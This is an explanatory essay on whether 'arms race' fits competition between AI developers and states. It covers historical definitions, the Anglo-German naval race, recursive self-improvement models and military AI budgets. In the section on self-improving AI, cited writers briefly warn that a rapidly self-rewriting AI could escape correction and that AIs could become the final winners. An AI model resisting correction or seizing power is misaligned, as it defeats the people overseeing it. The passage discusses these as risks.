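# Is "arms race" the right description of competition between AI developers?

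## What an arms race is and how the term came to AI

An arms race is a build-up of military power by two or more rivals, each responding to what the others do or what it expects them to do. The usual examples are the naval contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union after the Second. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, executives, researchers and journalists have also used the term for the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Some are referring to the United States and China, others to the companies that build AI.

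People disagree about whether the phrase fits, and the answer affects a good deal of policy. A government that believes it is in an arms race has a reason to spend more, regulate less and distrust proposals for a pause. Those reasons weaken if its supposed rival wants something different or is paying little attention. They also weaken if the contest is only an innovation race, in which firms or countries try to develop or profit from a technology first and need not be enemies.

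### Definitions

The term dates from the late 1850s, when journalists applied it to the British and French navies, which were replacing sail with steam and wood with iron. People came to see arms races as a special danger only after the First World War. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Race*, politicians and the public could not explain such a long and terrible war by ordinary political calculation, so they seized on the idea that competition in arms had made it inevitable.

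The American political scientist Samuel Huntington gave one of the first scholarly definitions of an arms race. *Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) defines it as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or two coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. This definition excludes plenty of military spending. A state may buy weapons to help an industry, to reduce unemployment, or because it thinks it needs a certain force whatever other states have. The United States enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s without apparent regard to any other power, so Huntington did not count that expansion as part of an arms race.

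His conditions follow from the same idea. The two sides must be able to increase their strength out of their own resources. Their forces must be of the same kind, or of kinds meant to fight each other, as submarines and destroyers are; a country with only an army cannot race a country with only a navy. Above all, there must be "conscious awareness by each state" that its own arms policy depends on the other's. For Huntington, a state with an absolute goal decides how many ships or divisions it needs and stops there, while a state with a relative goal wants parity with a rival or superiority over it. If every state had absolute goals, there could be no arms races. Even one state that held consistently to an absolute goal would prevent a full-scale race, because its rival would have a fixed figure to aim at. But Huntington suspected that most absolute targets were a state's way of hiding from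 rivals the superiority it wanted, or of hiding from itself that it had to compete.

The strategist Colin Gray set similar conditions in his 1971 article "The Arms Race Phenomenon". There must be two or more parties "conscious of their antagonism", and each must shape its forces with attention to how well they would fight or deter the other. In the article's opening, excerpted in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, Gray applied the term to private groups as well as governments. The Ulster Volunteers and the Irish Volunteers, private militias on opposite sides of the dispute over Irish self-government, armed at the same time between 1910 and 1914, and Gray thought this as clear a case as anyone could wish for. He acknowledged that decisions a government makes because of a rival are very hard to tell from those it makes for domestic reasons. But he added that a rival probably cannot safely ignore a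 build-up just because it believes the motive is domestic.

States also replace old weapons routinely, whether or not they have a rival. Barry Buzan, a scholar of international security, therefore used "arms dynamic" for all the pressures that make states acquire forces and alter the ones they have, and kept "arms racing" for its most extreme form. At the other end of the scale Buzan put the maintenance of the military status quo, the ordinary upkeep of forces, with a grey area in between. Buzan and Herring (1998), in *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics*, reworked the framework for the years after the Cold War. As Buzan warned, fast technical change makes maintenance harder to distinguish from racing, because a state that is only keeping its forces up to date then buys new weapons about as fast as one that is racing.

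All these definitions depend on motive, which outsiders can seldom observe. For that reason, many scholars who work with spending figures now use the term "mutual military buildups" instead of "arms races", as Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou explain in a study of Greece and Turkey. Two countries may raise their spending at the same time by coincidence, or because both have gained access to a new technology. To call the build-up a race, scholars need evidence that each country had the other in mind. Gray himself lost confidence in the concept. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), he called it "mainly metaphor", although he also insisted that there was a Soviet-American arms race, in which the United States had chosen to jog while the Soviet Union ran. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) reports that Gray later decided the term could not be "defined usefully"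 at all, and that scholars still have no common definition.

Much of this doubt is about how to prove that a race is under way or tell one from everyday rivalry. Huntington and Gray, in his earlier work, largely agreed on what would have to be proved: that at least two parties see each other as rivals and are arming with each other in mind.

### The Anglo-German naval race

The naval race between Britain and Germany, which Huntington dates from 1898 to 1912, meets those conditions about as well as any case can. Germany, which already had a powerful army, began to build a battle fleet under the direction of Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. His "risk theory" at first called for a fleet smaller than the Royal Navy but large enough that fighting it would leave Britain too weak at sea to resist France and Russia. The plan backfired, because the German ships helped to push Britain closer to both countries.

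The contest reopened in 1906, when the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with steam turbines and an unprecedented number of heavy guns that made every older battleship less valuable. Britain had the most to lose, with 63 of the older ships to Germany's 26. Admiral John Fisher had pushed for the new design anyway, because other navies were close to building one. Germany saw a chance to compete on more equal terms. By 1908 it had authorised nine of the new ships, known as dreadnoughts, and Britain had authorised twelve. Britain's first battlecruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour, also appeared in 1908, and Germany responded that year with one of its own, the *Von der Tann*.

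In 1909 the British government suspected that Germany was building more ships than it had announced, and authorised four extra dreadnoughts. The suspicion was wrong, but the episode still fits the definition because Britain added ships in response to what it expected Germany to do. Germany came closest to Britain in 1911, when its strength in dreadnoughts and battlecruisers was 64 per cent of Britain's. The race slowed after 1912. The two governments never reached a formal agreement, but relations improved, Tirpitz accepted a ratio of sixteen British capital ships to ten German ones, and Germany turned its attention back to its army.

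Huntington used this history, among others, to distinguish quantitative races, in which each side builds more of the same weapon, from qualitative races, in which new weapons keep making the old ones obsolete. The side with more resources and more determination wins a quantitative race. In a qualitative race, each new weapon starts a new race. Huntington thought a lead in numbers usually lasts but a lead in technology never does, because separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and exploded a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the American one.

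### Who builds frontier AI, and what they may be racing towards

Unlike dreadnoughts, which governments commissioned, frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) come from companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among their best-known Chinese competitors. All of them rely on deep learning, a method whose performance has improved steadily for at least a decade as developers have used more data and computing power.

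Much of the talk of a race is about the AI that may follow today's models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The combined estimates of 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have shortened quickly since then, and many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

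The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI that is good at AI research could help to build a better successor, which could do the same in turn, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. Some writers conclude that the first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that lets it dominate all rivals permanently. Others doubt that change could come so fast, since even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. But the possibility alone makes competition between software companies sound like a matter of national defence.

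### From battleships to AI

In 2015 a group of prominent AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control. They wrote that the key question was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting", and they thought a race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pressed ahead with such weapons. They used the phrase in its old military sense, as a warning. Scharre (2021) responded to the letter in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, arguing that "there is no AI arms race". Scharre still considered military competition in AI real and dangerous, partly because the mere perception of a race could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing.

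By then the phrase had spread well beyond weapons. In July 2017 China's government published a national AI plan that aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan covered research and industry at large, so people who spoke of a race with China after that could mean much more than autonomous weapons. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh noticed the shift early, in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018). They observed that people were talking of a race in military settings "but also more broadly", and that this talk reflected real changes. States were announcing goals of global leadership, and industrial research groups were competing for a small pool of talented researchers.

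Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh considered the dangers of an actual race separately from the dangers of the race narrative. An actual race requires at least two parties that pursue the same goal and adjust their effort to each other, while a perceived race requires only one party that believes it has a competitor. They thought both could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would favour cooperation.

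The warning had little visible effect on usage. In 2022 *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, listed AI with space, cyber and hypersonic weapons as fields in which commentators had declared a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The commission wanted the American government to enter a race for AGI itself, nine years after researchers had asked the world to prevent a race.

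The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". The title uses "race" rather than "arms race", and the plan's introduction compares the contest to the space race. But David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power, a remark that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) quotes beside talk of a "digital Cold War". Rendall and colleagues cite the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" in order to win.

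The language has grown blunter in 2026. President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies, which have their own interests to press in Washington, talk this way too. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Critics have also organised, and in June the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays against the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest between the United States and China.

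### Weapons, nations and companies

The phrase has acquired three meanings over eleven years of use, and arguments about it often go wrong because people are using different ones.

The narrowest use of the term concerns weapons that use AI, such as autonomous drones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "AI arms race" this way and models the danger on the Cold War, with each side improving its weapons for fear of falling behind, neither gaining much, and both ending up at greater risk. These are literally arms, but it remains open whether there is a race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) allows that the label may be wrong and asks whether armed forces are racing or simply modernising. Armies that buy drones because drones work, for example, are not yet racing each other. This is Buzan's distinction between arms racing and ordinary upkeep, applied to military AI.

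A second meaning is national rivalry over AI in general. This is the rivalry that Sacks and the Action Plan described, and it is the subject of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers on how competition for AGI, above all between the United States and China, might affect international stability. The rivalry is over growth, technical standards and prestige as well as weapons. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, objects that "AI is not an arm" and that nobody spoke of an internet arms race 25 years ago, although the internet also changed a great deal. His objection is strong when applied to AI as a technology that businesses adopt to cut costs. It is weaker when applied to AGI if AGI would bring military supremacy, as some advocates of racing believe.

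The remaining sense of the term is rivalry between companies, which compete for researchers, customers and investment. According to Lewis, most AI competition is commercial. Dozens of private actors follow the market, and revenue and market share best measure who is ahead. In that case "arms race" is a figure of speech, and "innovation race" describes the same contest without implying that anyone is arming.

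A speaker can switch between these meanings within a single speech without saying so, but evidence for one kind of race is not necessarily evidence for another. If two armies buy drones in response to each other, that does not show that their governments are racing to build superintelligence, and competition between OpenAI and Google for customers is not evidence of a military race or a race to superintelligence.

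## Does AI competition have the features of a race, or of an arms race?

The word "race" covers several kinds of contest, and AI competition resembles some more than others. These contests differ in whether they have an end point, whether the competitors are pursuing a weapon, whether anyone can measure who leads, and whether coming first brings a lasting gain.

| Contest | End point? | A weapon? | Can one measure who leads? | Lasting gain from coming first? |
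|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race with a finish line (the first crew on the Moon) | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, at the line | The title lasts, but the practical gain may not |
| Arms race (British and German dreadnoughts) | No | Yes | Fairly well, if one can count the weapons | Seldom, because rivals build the same weapon |
| Innovation race (laboratories seeking the same patent) | Sometimes, for a single invention | Not necessarily | Partly | Only if patents, secrecy or know-how keep others out |
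| Ordinary market competition (carmakers) | No | No | Yes, by sales and profits | Seldom |

Most critics of the metaphor think AI development is better described as innovation and market competition. People who want their country to "win" AI have to show that there is something to win and that the winner could keep it.

### The missing finish line

The AI Action Plan invokes the space race, but the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. Better AI would not be enough for one country to win for good, because the other country would carry on with its own. The winner would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it afterwards, or threaten annihilation so convincingly that the rival submitted permanently. Arbel and Tokson suspect that officials who talk of winning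 have not thought that far. If the officials have, the professors argue, they owe voters an open debate about a war of domination. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* similarly says that neither governments nor companies have a clear picture of what winning would look like.

Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a lead would last. Rivals quickly copy what works in AI, and customers have little reason to stay with whoever came first. AI models have few of the network effects that make a product such as a social network more valuable as more people use it, and many users switch between models according to price and convenience. Arbel and Tokson concede that there are strong arguments on both sides of this point, and that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. But those leads depend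 on factories, enormous investment and skills that people learn only on the job, while ideas in AI can spread through published papers and researchers who change employers. Arbel and Tokson therefore consider an American lead worth having in the same way as a lead in any other global industry.

The objection that AI competition has no finish line counts more against "race" than against "arms race", because arms races never had finish lines. Britain and Germany did not agree on a number of dreadnoughts that would decide the winner, and their contest faded when Germany turned back to its army. The United States developed a hydrogen weapon first, but both superpowers kept competing. Arbel and Tokson describe military AI as "an ongoing accumulation of dangerous capabilities, with no fixed endpoint", which largely fits the buildup of battleships too. The lack of a finish line is a good reason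 not to promise victory, but two armed forces can still arm against each other without one.

Rivals in past arms races could count each other's weapons. Anyone with a list of British and German ships, for example, could work out how far behind Germany was. AI companies have no single ranking, because they change places on public leaderboards every month and users care about cost, speed and reliability as well as raw ability. Military AI is even harder to compare. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that a country can count its enemy's tanks and aircraft, but may have no way short of fighting to learn whose drone-swarming algorithm is better. He worried that this could make war more likely, since both sides might believe they were ahead. But rivals can still have an arms race when they measure each other's strength poorly, as Britain's mistaken alarm of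 1909 showed.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Many technologies that changed the world had no national winner. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog post from before the release of GPT-5, Scott Alexander gives electricity and cars as examples. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but companies such as Toyota and Tesla later became just as important. The United States does not base its car policy on a fear that better Chinese family cars will lead to better Chinese tanks.

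Alexander argues that nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. The atomic bomb left America's enemies with ordinary bombs, while the stealth bomber left them with planes that were slightly worse and slightly easier to detect. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind has a weaker model rather than no model. His one exception is AI that improves itself at enormous speed. He therefore accuses some opponents of delay of inconsistency, because they call AI just another technology when someone raises the dangers, but a race that must be won when someone proposes slowing down.

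Economists call inventions like electricity general-purpose technologies, because almost every industry finds a use for them. Diane Coyle puts AI in this class in the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026). Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity, and these depended on later inventions, of which she thinks the washing machine was arguably the most important. She also thinks people have confused competition between companies with competition between countries. A few large American and Chinese companies are fighting for market share, so one's gain is largely another's loss, but countries are more dependent on each other. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, and every national AI industry needs imported ones. She thinks the metaphor does most harm to the countries between the great powers, because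 it leads them to believe they can only choose which one to side with.

The historical comparison proves less than it seems to, however, because a general-purpose technology can change the balance of power. No country came to rule the world through electricity, but Scharre pointed out in the same interview that nations rose and fell during the Industrial Revolution according to how quickly they industrialised. The countries that gain most are those that put the technology to use, not necessarily those that invented it.

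In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) thinks the metaphor fits the United States and China but not other countries. He considers AI a "first-past-the-post" contest between those two, in which frontier models, computing power and talent help decide who dominates the world. Other countries, in his view, can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building a frontier model. His claim about the two leaders is harder to defend than his claim about the rest, because he also reports that openly available models keep catching up with the frontier within months, which makes it hard to say what the winner gains by getting there first.

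### A geopolitical innovation race

If states compete fiercely over a technology that is mostly not a weapon, the contest may need its own name. In a 2025 journal article, Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter proposed "geopolitical innovation race", meaning a struggle for technological supremacy between networks of companies, states and research institutions that also cooperate. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a notice from Schmid and Reuter's research group, PEASEC, presents the term as a middle ground. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter explain in a German summary, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, that "innovation race" alone seemed too narrowly economic.

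The researchers analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union, including China's 2017 AI plan and the 2021 final report of the American National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They looked at who stands to gain or lose, who takes part, what the motives are, and how the papers characterise AI.

In a pure arms race, one side's gain is the other's loss. The strategy papers are inconsistent on this. American papers stress leadership and treat success as an advantage over others, while European ones usually describe cooperation that can benefit everyone. In an arms race, states also act as single units, but these governments present themselves as steering large networks. In the American papers the network is a free-market "ecosystem", and in the Chinese ones it links ministries, provinces and leading companies. Security is one of several motives,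 alongside growth and status. A Chinese document mentions "killer bees" and American ones mention military uses, but the papers far more often describe AI as a key technology for the economy and society. The researchers also found that governments had chances to cooperate across borders but rarely took them.

This is useful evidence that governments want AI for more than weapons. It is weaker evidence about how their armed forces see each other, because a government can leave its war plans out of a published strategy. The papers that Schmid and colleagues cite in the summary also date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and before a commission advising Congress proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Schmid and colleagues themselves note that the American state and its technology industry have drawn closer since 2025. Their term "geopolitical innovation race" is also very broad. They allow that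 such a race can leave everyone better off, or worse off as an arms race does, so it is hard to think of a rivalry over technology that would not qualify.

### Self-improving AI as a finish line

The best argument that AI competition has a finish line starts from the possibility that AI, unlike a power station, could design a better version of itself. The first country or company to reach this point might then gain a decisive strategic advantage.

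The argument begins with AI taking over the work of AI researchers, which is already happening. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic. AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

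If AI becomes as good at AI research as human experts and costs no more to run than it does today, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on the computers it already has, compared with the thousands of researchers that companies employ today. Each better model would provide a larger and more capable research force to build the next one. A company can put an improved model to work almost at once, while new chips and factories take years.

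This loop speeds up or dies down depending on whether the research force grows faster than the problems get harder. Researchers express this balance as a number, r. Progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Historical data on three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but these are very uncertain. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at those values and with no other obstacles, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

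*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that acceleration turns a small lead into a large one. If AI's capability doubles every six months, a rival six months behind has AI half as capable as the leader's, and that ratio holds as long as both sides improve at the same rate. If progress becomes ten times faster, six months contain ten doublings, and a rival six months behind has AI about a thousandth as capable as the leader's. The numbers are invented, but they show why even a slight lead at the right moment might be impossible to overcome.

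The remaining step is that better AI would give a country power over others. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could make a modest military lead decisive, for example in cyberspace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the prize a "strategic monopoly" and suggests that the first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely. If every step holds, the competition has a finish line at the point where AI research begins to sustain its own acceleration. Alexander doubts this will happen but agrees that it would be a real race, in which Americans could go to bed with China six months ahead and wake up to find that it had fusion power and starships.

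There are objections to each step. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, which are normal in technology, and point out that each further gain in AI has so far required a much larger increase in resources.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a way to measure how close the threshold is. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Let *a* be the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, *b* the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities, and *c* the effect of those capabilities on discovery. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself when

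*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, so companies need more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. For AI, the outcome also depends on how much *b* × *c*, AI's contribution to its own improvement, adds. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that each one-unit rise on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The actual figure has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and it has been rising lately. The higher estimates of *r* are consistent with this because they describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research.

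A shortage of computing power might hold back AI's self-improvement, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, built two models of this and got opposite answers. In the first, extra researchers can make up for the shortage, and AI could go on improving itself. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, more researchers are little use without more computing power, and vice versa. Chan and colleagues consider the question open for lack of data.

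Some of the work is also hard to speed up. Training a single model can take three months or more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that nobody can speed up chip-making without limit, and that self-improvement may stall if developers cannot evaluate new systems quickly and well enough. Arbel and Tokson expect the ultimate limits to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where other countries may have an advantage over the United States. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI will become very good at AI research without improving nearly as much at everything else.

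A runaway lead in AI would not necessarily give its owner power over a country with nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson observe that many of China's nuclear systems are not on networks and would be hard to disable by cyberattack. A government that feared permanent defeat might also attack before its rival gained such a lead. Even the first to gain it might not benefit. Alexander thinks nobody could correct an AI that was rewriting itself so quickly, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that the AIs themselves could be the final winners.

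As of autumn 2026, AI has at most a conditional finish line, and nobody knows exactly where it is. But the figure is rising, and 9 per cent is not far below 15. The evidence does not yet support a confident forecast that AI research has no finish line. If there is one, though, AI competition is less like past arms races, in which neither side could expect to win for good by getting somewhere first.

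### AI in the armed forces

Taken literally, "arms race" fits best where AI is used in weapons, but Scharre disputes the term even there. He told 80,000 Hours that scholars use it for above-normal defence spending caused by competition between two countries. A couple of years before the interview, Bloomberg journalists had searched the American defence budget and concluded that about 1 per cent of it went on AI. Senior officials called AI their top priority, but Scharre inferred from the spending that their real priority was the Joint Strike Fighter.

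He calls the contest an "adoption competition" instead. Chinese laboratories may be six to twelve months behind American ones, but he reckons the American armed forces are at least five years behind the laboratories, and perhaps ten. A year's lead in the technology therefore means very little to them. Finding good ways to use it matters more, as it did with tanks and aeroplanes.

The 1 per cent figure is out of date, at least as a guide to what the Pentagon wants. According to the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the request for 2027 includes $48.9 billion for AI, nearly all of it for computing infrastructure, and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. AI is about 3.4 per cent of the $1,450 billion total, and AI and drones together are about 7 per cent. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the group responsible for autonomous warfare received $225.9 million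 in 2026 and would get $54.6 billion in 2027. In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he wanted about $50 billion to increase the stockpile of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but both sums depend on the same kind of one-time funding and may overlap.

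The AI and drone money in the overview is still only a request, and it depends on Congress passing a special bill outside the regular defence budget. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, reports that leading Republicans in Congress were already doubtful about the special bill by the summer. The regular defence bill, as summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into ordinary funding, with drones among the priorities. Lackey, whose company sells AI planning software to the armed forces, also complains that an emergency request of $87.6 billion contained no dedicated money for the AI software that the president had just ordered the government to adopt. The gap Scharre describes between what officials say about AI and what they pay for has narrowed but still exists.

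If Congress provided the full amount, spending would certainly be above normal, but it would still be necessary to show that a rival's forces were the reason. The Pentagon says it is drawing on lessons from recent wars and wants to stay ahead of its adversaries, and its drone programme absorbed an earlier one designed particularly for the Pacific. This suggests the Pentagon has China in mind, but does not prove that Chinese drones explain the size of the request.

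The war in Ukraine is a clearer case of each side adapting to the other. Jamming breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian companies have added cameras and computers that let the drone lock on to a moving target and strike it without the pilot. Späth counts more than 200 companies in Ukraine's AI drone industry. These drones are clearly arms, but Huntington's definition of an arms race covers only peacetime build-ups, and Russia and Ukraine are at war. If there is an arms race, it is among the countries that are watching this war and arming for the next one.

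Those countries have also seen how AI can help the side that has more of it. In February 2026, an American system called Maven, which uses Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. In earlier tests, 20 people using Maven matched the work of a 2,000-person team from the 2003 Iraq war.

Scharre himself allows that there could be an arms race "in speed". If one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other may feel forced to do the same, even if it distrusts the machines. Each would be responding to the other, as Huntington's definition requires, but little of this would show up in budgets. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) rejects the idea of a single AI arms race and describes several overlapping competitions, in nuclear, cyber and air warfare, that AI intensifies. On that view, AI would be a component of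 weapons that states were already competing to build, as the steam turbine was in the dreadnought.

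## When does a race need two active participants?

Since Huntington, definitions of an arms race have required two parties that respond to each other. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applies that requirement to AI in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He objects to the story that the United States and China are racing for global dominance through AI, which he thinks began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. Babic and Wong (2026), writing in Fortune, describe the same story as a two-player race in which one country wins and the other loses.

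People race against records, and against rivals who have never heard of them, so it is less obvious than it sounds that a race needs two active participants. A government can also have reasons to hurry when nobody else is competing. The answer depends largely on what the second competitor has to do before there is a race.

### What makes a participant active

The counterpart is the party that a company or state believes it is racing. To be an active participant, it has to exist, seek the same goal, know about the rivalry, and adjust its effort to what the other side does. A real counterpart can easily meet some of these conditions but not others.

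A runner training against the clock has no opponent, but she may run as hard as anyone in an Olympic final, so her speed is not evidence that anyone is chasing her. On Huntington's account, the American navy of the 1880s also had no opponent to race. The same is true of a laboratory that hurries towards AGI only because its founders have set themselves a date.

Suppose a runner wrongly thinks someone is chasing her. Her fear may be sincere and her effort is real, but the race is only perceived. There may be nobody behind her, or just somebody out for a walk. The Allied scientists who feared a German atomic bomb, and the Americans who feared a "missile gap" in the late 1950s, had real opponents who were doing less than they supposed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese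 "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. An official who believed the warning would have been in a perceived race, whatever China was doing.

If one runner is running 100 metres and another a marathon, neither can beat the other, even if they are watching each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", by which he meant efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products.

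Whether two parties have the same goal depends partly on how broadly one describes it, since almost everyone who works on AI wants "leadership" in something. Rivals also don't have to build the same thing. According to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, castle builders and the makers of siege engines had an arms race, although one group wanted walls to stand and the other wanted them to fall. The better test is whether one side's success makes the other's less likely, but this can be hard to judge from outside, because builders with different aims can build the same data centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that some people will want their country to win a race to AGI, while others will think AGI a fantasy and want only to stay ahead in an important but normal technology, and that both aims can justify some of the same actions.

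A follower who only keeps pace is a harder case. She speeds up and slows down with the leader but doesn't want to pass. Taken literally, Ó hÉigeartaigh's words exclude her, because she is not trying to win. Huntington's definition includes her, because parity with a rival is also a relative goal. The looser reading is better for arms races, because Tirpitz at first wanted a fleet smaller than the Royal Navy, and Britain still had to respond to it. The difference between the two kinds of rival matters when the leader eases off, since a follower who wants only to keep up will ease off too, while one who wants to win will overtake.

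A runner who would start only if she saw someone else run is not yet in a race, and if nobody runs there never will be one. Rendall and colleagues think China could be in roughly this position. They don't think it is obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to try if the race narrative takes hold. People who want the United States to hurry can point out that China is able to compete, and their critics can answer that hurrying would prompt it to do so.

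The same conditions apply to the party that believes it is racing. Rendall and colleagues observe that the American government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. A government trying to win a race would probably not let its rival buy the equipment. A party can also have a real competitor but name the wrong one. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that there is a race to AGI, but that American companies are running it against each other.

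Of the four conditions, knowledge matters mainly because people can seldom react to something they know nothing about. Biologists don't require it. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs wrote in 1979 of an arms race between foxes and rabbits, in which faster foxes leave only the faster rabbits to breed, and faster rabbits leave only the faster foxes to breed. The foxes don't know about the race, which takes place between lineages over many generations. It is an arms race because each lineage changes as a result of changes in the other.

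Reaction is therefore the most important condition. It is also the hardest to check, because it depends on what the other side would have done if the first had acted differently. The best-known attempt to define it precisely is a century old.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist and a Quaker who did important work on the mathematics of weather. While serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, he began to describe the causes of war in equations, which he published in 1919. The model of an arms race that came out of this work has two of them:

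d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* is the first side's level of arms, *y* is the rival's, and d*x*/d*t* is the rate at which *x* changes, which is positive when the first side is building up.

The term *ky* means that the first side adds arms faster the more its rival has, and *k* measures how strongly it responds. The term −*ax*, which Richardson called fatigue, slows the first side down, because the more arms it already has, the more it pays to maintain them and the harder it finds it to add more. The constant *g*, for grievance, covers whatever would lead the first side to arm even if the rival had nothing. In the second equation, *l*, *b* and *h* do the same jobs for the rival. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes *k* and *l* as "mutual fear" and *a* and *b* as "internal brakes".

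Richardson did not specify what *x* and *y* measure, so one can apply his equations to AI by letting *x* and *y* stand for the computing power of two laboratories. Then *k* is how much faster a laboratory buys chips because its competitor has more, *a* reflects its electricity bills and its investors' patience, and *g* covers its reasons for buying chips even without a competitor, such as paying customers and scientific curiosity.

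Suppose, for illustration, that *a* and *b* are both 1, and *g* and *h* are both 10. Each side stops building when its brake cancels its reasons to build. For the first side, this happens when *x* = *ky* + 10.

| What happens | *k* | *l* | First side ends at | Rival ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both react moderately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the first side reacts | 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Only the first side reacts, and it wrongly believes the rival stands at 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
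| Both react strongly | 1.2 | 1.2 | No limit | No limit |
| Only the first side reacts, strongly | 1.2 | 0 | 22 | 10 |

Each side would have 10 on its own. When both react moderately to each other, each rises to 20. If only the first side reacts, the rival stays at 10 and the first side settles at 15. There is still a build-up, but part of it is a response to a rival that is not reacting.

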